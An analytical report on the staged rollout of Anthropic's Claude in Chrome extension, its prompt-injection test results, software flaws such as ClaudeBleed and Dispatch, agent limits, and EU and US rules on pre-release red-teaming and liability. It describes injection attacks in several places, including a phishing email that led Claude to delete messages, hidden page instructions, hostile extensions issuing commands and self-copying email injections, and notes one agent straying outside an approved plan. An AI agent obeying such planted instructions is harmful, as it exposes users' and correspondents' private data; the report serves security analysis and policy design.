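In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to successively larger groups and sets conditions the product must meet before each expansion. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is the best-documented example among AI agents. It went from 1,000 users to general release in a year, although the conditions for expanding were vague and serious flaws appeared during the rollout.

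### What a developer can ration

A developer can limit the number of users, the agent's powers, or both. The expected harm from hijackings is roughly

users × chance that an agent is hijacked × damage per hijacking

Capping the number of users reduces how many people are exposed but does not protect those who are admitted. Limiting what the agent can do mainly reduces the damage from each incident, which protects every user and the people whose messages are in their inboxes. If a developer admits ten times as many users and simultaneously gives the agent a power that doubles the damage, expected harm rises twentyfold. If incidents then increase, staff will also struggle to tell which change was responsible.

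A staged rollout needs criteria for when the product is ready for outsiders and which outsiders may use it. It also needs monitoring that can detect failures users don't report. The conditions for expanding access should preferably be numerical thresholds set in advance, because a company that picks a threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one it has already met. The developer also needs a way to withdraw the feature quickly.

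Anthropic's pilot had most of these parts in some form. In the announcement, Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browsers and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups. This was meant to protect users from the agent, whereas Anthropic later restricted Claude Mythos Preview to limit misuse of that model's hacking ability. Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to get its attack success rates "much closer to zero". That aim is sensible but too vague for an outsider to check.

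### From 1,000 users to general release

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. With the safeguards, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing, and the overall success rate of the attacks fell to 11.2%.

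Anthropic ran these tests in the extension's autonomous mode, so users who had to approve risky actions had some extra protection. With only 123 cases, chance could move a rate of 11.2% by five or six percentage points in either direction. Cases from the same scenario probably also resemble each other, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

A separate "challenge" set contained four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in an invisible form field or a tab's title. The safeguards reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to zero. But Anthropic had designed safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well they work against other ways of hiding instructions in a page.

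Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* give the dates of the expansions up to December 2025. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the general release on 27 August 2026. Max is Anthropic's most expensive plan for individuals.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Powers added at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading pages, clicking and moving between sites |
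| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs at once |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, as a beta | Scheduled tasks, and carrying out an approved plan without asking again |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers, as a beta | Repeating recorded workflows, and control from other Claude products |
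| August 2026 | All paying subscribers, as a finished product | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe |

At every stage except the last, Anthropic increased both the number of users and the agent's powers. Several of the new powers also reduced supervision. A scheduled task can run when nobody is watching, and a user who approves a whole plan isn't asked to approve each step.

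The first expansion came after only three weeks. The September release notes list new features but no new attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the rates had moved closer to zero. Ten thousand users is a small group, and Anthropic may have had a much larger release in mind when it set that goal. It did publish new test results with the November expansion.

The December expansion let anyone who paid for Claude install the extension, without selecting users for skill or tolerance of risk. Anthropic still called it a beta, but with access this wide and prompt injection unsolved, it was in effect testing the extension by releasing it. By May 2026 the extension had more than 7 million downloads, according to CyberInsider, though some of the people who downloaded it may never have used it.

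Even so, Anthropic expanded this product more slowly than some of its others. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, opened to all Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to the cheaper Pro plan four days later. It became generally available on 9 April, 87 days after the Max release.

### Why the success rates don't form a trend

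Anthropic's results of 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0.3% come from three different tests, so only figures within the same row of this table are comparable.

| Published | Attacks in the test | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6%, without the new safeguards | 11.2%, with them |
| November 2025 | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 7.6%, Opus 4.5 with old safeguards | 1.4%, Opus 4.5 with new safeguards |
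| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | 16.7%, Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | 0.3%, Fable 5 with current safeguards |

The November test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic found that the original safeguards had little effect on it, reducing its success rate from 13.8% to 10.7% against Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% against Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards brought the rates down to 2.0% and 1.4%. The rate for Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, was 2.4%, so the headline figure somewhat overstated the protection for people who kept the default.

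These rates are the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Each bar in Anthropic's chart covers roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, or a few dozen environments at 100 attempts each, so a rate of 1.4% would mean about 30 to 45 successes. Anthropic's figures don't show whether those successes all came from one environment, which would mean the agent had a single bad weakness, or were spread evenly, which would mean a persistent attacker got through nearly everywhere. Anthropic conceded that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

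The last row shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the attacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, its newest models had reached a 0% failure rate on the evaluation first developed for the pilot, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the rate Anthropic had published for it that month. The model was the same, but Anthropic had found better attacks. It had also changed its grading and allowed the model extended thinking, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

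The 1.4% was an honest measurement, but a skilled attacker might have done much better against the product that beta users had in late 2025. The August 2026 results could look equally optimistic in a year.

The results are still good evidence of improvement. On this harder test, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 with the current safeguards, and Anthropic confirmed by hand that the few successful attacks against Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. But the announcement doesn't state whether the attackers could study those safeguards and adapt to them.

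Outside researchers were still carrying out successful attacks that summer. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, describes one presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. When a user asked Claude to summarise an inbox, the attack stole the user's email, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Borah, who works for a company that sells security for AI agents, gives no success rate, so the attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it shows how much damage one successful attack can do.

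### Flaws that the attack tests didn't cover

The extension also had ordinary software flaws, which a test of how well Claude resists malicious text would not reveal. The first flaw let any website send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. Researchers reported it about a week after Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers. According to BeyondMachines, Anthropic released a corrected version on 15 January 2026.

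In the spring, LayerX found another flaw, which it called ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, but didn't check which program on the page had sent them. Another browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore give Claude orders. LayerX warned that a malicious extension could read the user's email, send messages and delete data. Anthropic restricted commands from outside the extension to a fixed set of tasks.

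That restriction was an improvement, but The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another extension could still start one of nine approved tasks, including ones that read the user's email, latest document or calendar. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click that started a task came from a person or a program. Manifold Security had reported this to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the earlier report.

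The faulty code was still there eight versions later. The Hacker News independently confirmed this by unpacking the 7 July version, and there was still no patch on 14 July. The researchers' proposed fix for the false click was one line of code.

The danger depended heavily on the user's settings. By default, Claude asked for approval before reading anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. For users who had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and the rating rose to 9.6. An attacker also had to get a malicious extension into the user's browser first, an obstacle that it is not unusual for criminals to overcome.

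In September, Borah described ClaudeBleed as closed, though the only fix he identifies was partial, and researchers got around it within a day. The general release announcement discusses prompt injection at length but not these flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether fixing them was a condition for leaving beta. It should have been, because expanding access exposes more people to every known flaw, whatever the attack success rate.

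A developer may be slow to withdraw a feature. Another Anthropic feature, Claude Dispatch, let people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, explains how a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run programs on that computer, even if the extension was on a different machine. Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report and later said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

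On that schedule, the flaw remained exploitable for more than five months. Anthropic may have had other reasons for retiring Dispatch, and people who relied on it needed time to adjust. But a developer can switch off a dangerous function at once and decide later whether to bring it back, as Meta did when it turned off Instagram's password reset tool. Weizman adds that other Claude features let a web session control an agent on the user's machine, so removing Dispatch doesn't remove the weakness.

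### Limits on what an agent can do

In the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from categories of website including financial services, adult content and pirated material. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to empty a bank account, but it protects less if the agent can still read email, because many services send password resets there. A hijacked agent could also send stolen data to the many sites that aren't blocked. Companies that use the extension can instead restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, which should exclude most addresses that an attacker controls.

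Claude asked pilot users to confirm individual actions before it published something, bought something or shared personal data. Borah points out that people who see too many requests tend to switch to a more permissive mode, which removes the protection. Approving a plan in advance doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one test Borah describes, the agent visited a site outside the approved plan, although nobody was attacking it.

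At general release, Anthropic let software approve most actions. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check that compares each consequential action, such as sending a message or downloading a file, with what the user asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. Claude still asks the user before making purchases or sharing personal data. This may well be safer than asking a person to approve fifty actions, since people get tired and bored. But the check gives little protection when an attacker can supply the request, as the flaws in the extension allowed.

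OpenAI took a different approach with Atlas, a browser it closed in August 2026. It released Atlas to the public at once but limited what the agent could do. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI. In documentation that Willison quotes, OpenAI also said the agent had no access to saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT's memories. These limits would have contained many attacks on the computer itself. They protected email much less, since an agent logged in to an inbox needs no password to read it.

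OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode for its agent. Websites recognise returning users by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores. According to an OpenAI help page, the agent didn't use any existing cookies in this mode, so websites didn't recognise the user. A hijacked agent then had no private account to steal from unless the user approved a login. Logged-out use is the strongest of these limits because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But it also rules out answering email, booking through an existing account and most of the other tasks that developers advertise.

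Atlas's Watch Mode left the agent logged in to the user's accounts and relied on the user to watch it. The agent paused when the user looked away, which could stop a slow theft that takes many visible steps. But a single harmful click can be over before the user reacts, and Willison found that the pause didn't always work.

When Google added agent features to Chrome, it limited who could use them and what the agent could do. It released them in January 2026 to US subscribers of its paid AI plans, having described the main protections a month earlier. A second model checks each planned action without reading the web page, so text on the page can't easily influence it. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use for a given task, and the agent asks the user before making a purchase or signing in with a saved password. Like the layers around Muse, these protections are designed on the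 assumption that an attacker may sometimes fool the main model.

Staged rollouts and limits on agents' actions don't protect every route to the assistant. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single malicious extension could take over AI features in five products, including Claude's extension and Google's assistant in Chrome. Some demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data.

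Limits on what an agent can do also tend to loosen as a product matures. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reports that OpenAI was moving features it had tested in Atlas to its desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app's browser can download files, which Atlas's agent could not do. A good record under the old limits is therefore weak evidence about the new product. Adding a capability should count as a new rollout stage, with its own tests, even if the number of users stays the same.

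### How many sessions a preview needs

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake, such as sending a document to the wrong person, once in 10,000 sessions, where a session is one task that a user gives the agent. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 independent sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A thousand users would take a month to run that many sessions if each used the agent once a day, or ten weeks if each used it three times a week.

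Anthropic kept its pilot at 1,000 users for 21 days. If each person ran one session a day, there would be 21,000 sessions and an 88% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. At three sessions a week, there would be 9,000 sessions and a 59% chance. The next stage had 10,000 users, who would have produced 30,000 sessions in three days at one session each per day. A small first group therefore doesn't much hinder finding accidental failures of this kind, as long as the developer is willing to wait.

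Noticing mistakes is the harder problem. If staff notice only a tenth of them, they need ten times as many sessions before they can expect to see one.

| How often the mistake happens | Sessions needed if staff notice every case | Sessions needed if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 100,000 sessions | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

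A preview with 1,000 daily users would take more than eight years to reach the last figure in the table. Better monitoring can achieve the same result as a much larger preview without exposing more people.

A developer who sees a mistake once also can't tell how common it is. If it happens in one of every 10,000 sessions, the developer should expect three cases in 30,000 sessions but could easily see one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take around 100 cases, or a million sessions. After a repair, the developer would need another 30,000 sessions without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000.

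The calculation assumes that later users will resemble the early ones, which Anthropic's entry criteria made unlikely. People without sensitive set-ups are the right people to expose first, but their sessions reveal little about how the agent behaves in an accountant's browser. A developer could admit some higher-risk users at each later stage, with tighter limits on the agent for them at first.

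### Why criminals may ignore a small preview

Accidental failures happen at some natural rate, so enough sessions will reveal them. Attacks happen only when somebody expects to gain from them, and this is the main objection to relying on a preview. Suppose that an attacker can reach 10% of an agent's users, that 1% of those attacks succeed, and that each success is worth $500. The attack then earns

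0.10 × 0.01 × $500 = $0.50 per user

Suppose an attacker would make $0.50 per user, which is $500 from 1,000 users and $500,000 from a million. If the attack costs $10,000 to develop, nobody motivated by money will develop it until the product has about 20,000 users. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any attack with a substantial fixed cost. A preview with fewer users than the threshold will probably see few attacks whether or not the agent is secure, so their absence is almost no evidence of security.

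Some injections already on the web target any agent that reads the page, so they can reach users even in a small release. An attacker may also target one particular person. Early users of expensive AI products probably include many programmers, whose accounts can lead to a company's code. But the objection is correct for mass theft. Anthropic hoped its pilot would reveal "new attack patterns" that controlled tests lacked, but 1,000 subscribers were unlikely to attract many criminals.

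A developer can answer the objection by paying bounties to attackers who join the preview. A criminal's income depends on how many people use the product, but a bounty can be just as large on the first day. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that Weizman's research on the extension attack that affected five products earned more than $20,000 in bounties and led Google and Microsoft to issue patches.

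Paid attackers should get accounts that the developer has filled with realistic but invented emails and documents, so that no real correspondence is at risk. They should be paid partly for their time, because a bounty that pays only for success encourages people to look for easy flaws and leave. They also need access to each new capability before ordinary users get it. The developer could then set a condition for release that outsiders can understand, for example that ten skilled attackers, given a month, have failed to send a document out of a test account.

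Paid attackers still work on prepared accounts. To learn what happens in real ones, the developer can plant harmless test attacks, much as companies send their own employees fake phishing emails. With the users' agreement, it could send them messages that tell the agent to open a blank page the developer controls. A visit to the page would show that the agent had obeyed, without exposing anything in the inbox. The developer would learn how often agents obey such messages in inboxes full of real newsletters, receipts and family emails, and whether users refuse the request when the agent asks for approval.

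Planted attacks also test the monitoring, because the developer knows how many there were. If 100 succeed and staff notice 40, they are probably missing more than half of similar real attacks. They would then need about 75,000 sessions, not 30,000, for a 95% chance of noticing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. The true detection rate may be lower, since criminals try to avoid detection and a planted attack uses a method the developer already knows. Anthropic's accounts of its rollout mention automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use, but no planted attacks on pilot users.

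Some dangers appear only when many people use an agent, regardless of who attacks it. OpenAI's automated attacker produced injections that copy themselves into outgoing email. Suppose a hijacked agent sends such an email to 50 contacts, and the injection works on 10% of the agents that read it. The attack grows only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average, which requires more than 20% of the contacts to use a vulnerable agent. In a preview with 1,000 users scattered across the country, hardly any of the contacts would have one, and the attack would die out after the first email. A developer would have to test for this kind of spread in a simulation with thousands of connected inboxes.

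## Legal duties to test before release and liability afterwards

No law required Anthropic to limit the first release of its Chrome extension to 1,000 users. As of December 2026, no EU or federal US law requires a developer to have independent testers attack a finished consumer agent before it goes on sale. Existing laws cover parts of the problem, and in December 2027 the EU will add a general duty to sell secure software.

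### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models and systems, its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of products that contain software, and its Product Liability Directive governs who pays when a defective product causes harm. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to the dates in Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

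| Applies from | Duty | Does it cover an email agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models | Only the model inside it |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | Yes, if users install it |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: liability for defective software | Yes, but only for some kinds of loss |
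| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: cybersecurity of stand-alone high-risk systems | Rarely |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements for products | Yes, if users install it |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems built into other products | Rarely |

Article 55 of the AI Act is the closest thing the EU has to a red-teaming law. It requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out and document adversarial testing of the model, but not of the browser or app around it. The testing is aimed at "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats to things like public health and public security. A developer could probably comply by testing whether its model helps people make weapons, without testing whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in an email. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may have no duty under this article.

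Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants and assessing credit. An ordinary email assistant isn't on the list, though it might count as high-risk if an employer used it to sort job applications.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant. It covers software that users install and the developer's own remote services that the software needs to work. The Act should therefore cover a browser like Comet or an extension like Claude for Chrome when it is sold in the EU. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, which says that software that runs remotely usually falls outside the Act. An agent that people use only through a website may therefore not be covered, even if it reads the same inbox as an agent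 with an app.

From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell covered products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the annex reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. The Act calls a flaw exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions", and prompt injection seems to fit that definition. If the whole class of attack counts as one known vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell a browser agent, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. But if only specific attacks count, a developer that avoids looking for them will have few known vulnerabilities to fix.

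The Commission's guidance suggests a better reading of the Act. According to Orrick, manufacturers can't eliminate all risk, but they may sell a product only once they have sufficiently addressed the risk that remains. They can't base that standard on their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available protections aren't enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A company that can't reliably stop injections might therefore have to prevent its agent from sending email without asking. Manufacturers must also test regularly and update the tests as new threats appear, so rerunning an old attack set won't be enough. The guidance isn't legally binding, though, and courts may read the Act differently.

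The Act also makes an exception for unfinished software, such as a beta version. A developer may release it without meeting the Act's requirements if it is available only for as long as testing requires and carries a visible sign that it doesn't comply. An explanatory passage adds that the developer should assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. The exception has no maximum number of users or days, so it comes close to legalising testing through release. But the release must still be only for testing. Anthropic offered its extension to all paying subscribers as a beta for about eight months, and people used it for real work. A regulator could reasonably doubt that a similar release in 2028 met that condition.

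Agents on sale before 11 December 2027 have to meet the security requirements only after a "substantial modification". A new feature can count as one if it changes what the agent is for or increases its risk. Companies add features so often that these older agents probably won't stay exempt for long.

The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, and it covers older products too. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell the affected users. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. Before Meta discovered the Instagram takeovers, users had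 complained about password resets they hadn't requested. A rule like this would have given the company a stronger reason to investigate those complaints.

The duty to report an exploited flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's proof of concept therefore doesn't trigger a report, and neither does a theft that leaves no trace. Breaches of the reporting duty or the security requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

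### Who pays in the EU when an agent causes harm

EU countries must bring their laws into line with the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. According to Inside Privacy, it covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Reed Smith notes that poor cybersecurity or a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and that companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Supplying an agent "as-is" therefore won't protect a developer from these claims.

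Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the Directive introduces duties to disclose evidence. These duties could matter a great deal for agents because the developer usually holds the logs that show what happened. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection because developers describe the problem as unsolved in their announcements.

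The Directive has a large gap, though, because privacy infringements and purely financial losses don't create liability under it by themselves (recital 24). If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photos, the owner may have a claim for the destroyed data, but may have none if the agent sends private letters to a stranger, unless the leak also causes harm the Directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm. People can seek compensation for misuse of their data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but they generally have to show that somebody broke the data protection rules. The EU had planned a separate law on AI liability but withdrew the proposal in February 2025, according to Nemko Digital's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

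### What US law and official testing cover

The main federal consumer-protection law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the Commission use this rule against the hotel company Wyndham over weak data security.

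A hijacked agent could meet the test, because users can't easily avoid the injury and the people they correspond with can't avoid it at all. Warnings help a company against a charge of deception. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have misled people about a weakness it described at launch. The hardest question would be whether the agent's benefits outweigh the injury, and for a useful product with few known victims, they probably would. Section 5 also doesn't require testing before release. The state law that made Meta report the Instagram breach likewise applies only after something has gone wrong.

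Official testing before release is voluntary. CAISI, the government body that found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, made new agreements in May 2026 that let it evaluate companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In January it also asked companies, academics and security researchers how to develop and deploy AI agents securely, according to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. The request isn't binding, but it could lead to a standard that courts and regulators use to judge whether a developer was careful.

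The White House has also prepared a framework for vetting frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Secrecy may be sensible for tests of whether a model will help with weapons, since publishing a test could help someone cheat on it. It is much less useful to a person choosing an email agent, who can't tell whether the government examined anything relevant.

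On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

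The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. There is also no dated commitment to publish the results. The accord covers models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, and an auditor could interpret that to include hijacked agents. A narrower interpretation might exclude them, because an agent that forwards tax documents to a thief is using an account that its owner deliberately connected.

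### Why the state frontier laws may not apply

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws apply mainly to large developers of the most powerful models and mainly address catastrophic risk. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or committing a crime without meaningful human oversight.

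A leaked inbox falls far below that threshold. If each victim lost $500, an incident would need two million victims to cause $1 billion in losses. The Instagram takeovers affected 20,225 people, so at the same rate they would have caused about $10 million, or 1% of the threshold. Much of the harm from a leak, such as a stranger reading someone's medical news, isn't a loss of property. An injection that copied itself through millions of inboxes might reach the threshold, but a law that applies only at that scale gives little protection against the ordinary thefts that are more likely.

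These laws also focus on whoever trains the model. A smaller company that builds an agent on a rented model may have no duties under them, even though that company decides which accounts the agent can use and what the agent can do without asking.

Federal proposals have a similar focus. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

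### A workable red-team requirement

A law on consumer agents could require developers to pass a test before release. Evidence on how tests fail can help define that requirement.

1. **The whole product as shipped.** Testers attack the app, its default settings and its connected services together. Separate reviews can miss chains like the one in ChatGPT Agent.
2. **Adaptive attackers with a stated budget.** Testers may change their attacks after each failure, and the law states the minimum number of people, days and attempts. Otherwise a developer could pass by hiring weak attackers for an afternoon.
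3. **Independent testers.** The developer pays a fee, but a public body assigns the testers, so they don't depend on a satisfied client for their next job. They also need legal protection for their work.
4. **A threshold tied to the agent's powers.** An agent that can do more damage has to meet a lower attack success rate.
5. **Published results.** The public gets the success rates, the budget and the kinds of failure, without the text of any attack that still works.
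6. **Retesting after major updates.** A new model, a new power or a new way into the product requires a new test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) propose a similar arrangement for frontier models, in which the government might accredit independent testers but would impose all binding consequences itself. That division would suit agents too, because private firms employ many of the skilled attackers, but a firm that competes for developers' business is badly placed to block a developer's launch.

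The threshold is the hardest part to set. One way is to choose an acceptable expected loss per user and work backwards:

highest acceptable success rate = acceptable monthly loss per user / (attacks per user per month × damage per hijacking)

Suppose that lawmakers accept an expected loss of 10 cents per user per month, and that each user's agent meets one attack a month. For an email agent, the formula gives these limits:

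| What the agent may do without asking | Assumed damage per hijacking | Highest acceptable success rate | Attempts without a success needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise messages and write drafts | $10 | 1% | 300 |
| Send messages to existing contacts | $100 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Send messages and files to anyone | $1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The dollar figures are invented, and no formula can replace the political judgement needed to put a price on private letters. But the table shows how quickly the burden of proof should grow with an agent's powers. Thirty thousand attempts is a realistic number, since both Gray Swan contests drew far more.

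A rule that allows no successful attacks would fail many good products by bad luck. An agent whose true rate of successful attacks is a quarter of the limit would fail such a test 53% of the time. A longer test that allows a few successful attacks is fairer. For the strictest limit, five or fewer successful attacks in 105,000 attempts would give the same assurance as none in 30,000, and the same agent would pass about 95% of the time.

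Because adaptive attempts aren't independent, passing would show only that the agent withstood a known amount of effort.

### Testing an email agent

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent with all the powers in the table. Ten skilled attackers and an automated attacker have a month to test it. They get documents explaining how the protections work, and accounts full of realistic but invented mail, with a calendar and file storage. They may send emails, share files and invitations, build web pages, and combine injections with ordinary software flaws.

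The rules have to define a successful attack before the test starts. An attack succeeds if private text leaves the account, whether the user or a friend wrote it, if the agent sends or permanently deletes something without the required approval, or if the attacker changes the agent's memory or settings in a way that affects later tasks. It also succeeds if the agent asks the user to approve a harmful action but describes it as harmless.

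Suppose that in the second week a fake invoice makes the agent forward a contract to a stranger. The company adds separate software that blocks attachments to new addresses unless the user approves. The testers then get their full budget again, so the company can't pass just by blocking that invoice. If the agent now meets the 0.1% limit but not the 0.01% limit, the company may launch it on the condition that it can write to existing contacts but must ask the user before sending anything to anyone else.

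Three months later, the company adds a phone app and a feature for sharing conversations. Both need testing, as Muse's Mac app and shared chats did. The company could test a small patch more briefly if the testers try new variations of the attack the patch was meant to stop.

### Objections to a testing duty

A testing duty would amount to a ban if the law demanded perfection, since no agent has an attack success rate of zero. Under a less strict duty, the email agent above could still be released with fewer powers. Developers would also have a commercial reason to build protections outside the model, since these could let their agents keep more powers. Some convenient products would be delayed or never released. That is a real drawback, but it seems justified for an agent that can send anyone's files to a stranger.

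Test results also go out of date quickly. Opus 4.5 looked far more secure in Anthropic's November 2025 test than in the harder test Anthropic used the following August. A pass should therefore expire, perhaps after six months, even if the developer has changed nothing. Retesting creates work for testers, and delays could hold up finished products. If the testers run late, the law could let a product launch at a lower level of power until they finish. This would avoid the loophole that the Institute for Security and Technology found in automatic approval.

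The cost objection is stronger. If ten attackers cost $20,000 each for a month, the test costs $200,000 before computing costs. That is 20 cents per user for a company with a million users and $20 for one with 10,000. Large developers could easily pay this, but it could keep new competitors out. Public funding for small companies' tests would help, and so would a lighter test for agents with few users and few powers. But a small user base alone doesn't justify an exemption, because an agent used by 500 accountants can expose thousands of clients.

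A testing duty is even harder to apply to free software, because charging volunteers $200,000 to test a program like OpenClaw would stop them from publishing it. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts free software that nobody monetises, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for that product's security. A testing duty could make the same distinction. This would leave OpenClaw's ordinary users unprotected, which is a serious gap given how many flaws researchers have found in it.

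Official approval can also distort the market. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that developers of models with downloadable weights don't know whether they can submit them for federal review, and that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed products. Certification could likewise lead customers to choose a certified agent even when an uncertified one is safer. Publishing the test methods and letting any developer apply would reduce the problem.

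Users may assume that an agent is safe because it passed a security test. The published result should instead state what happened, for example that ten attackers spent a month trying to steal email and succeeded four times. People would still read too much into it, as they do with most labels, so courts shouldn't treat a pass as a complete defence when a hijacked agent causes harm.

### Liability and affirmative safety as alternatives

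One big advantage of liability over a testing duty is that regulators don't have to know in advance which test is right. A developer that expects to pay for hijackings has a reason to prevent them by whatever method works, including methods no regulator has thought of. Liability also compensates victims, which testing doesn't.

Liability only works well when victims can discover the harm and trace it to the agent. Suppose attackers hijack the agents of 10,000 users a month and each user loses $500, for a total of $5 million. If only one victim in twenty can prove a claim, the developer pays $250,000 a month, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 million a month to prevent all the losses. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it doesn't help victims discover a leak. Lawsuits are also slow. In 2026, Tesla was still appealing a verdict over a 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida.

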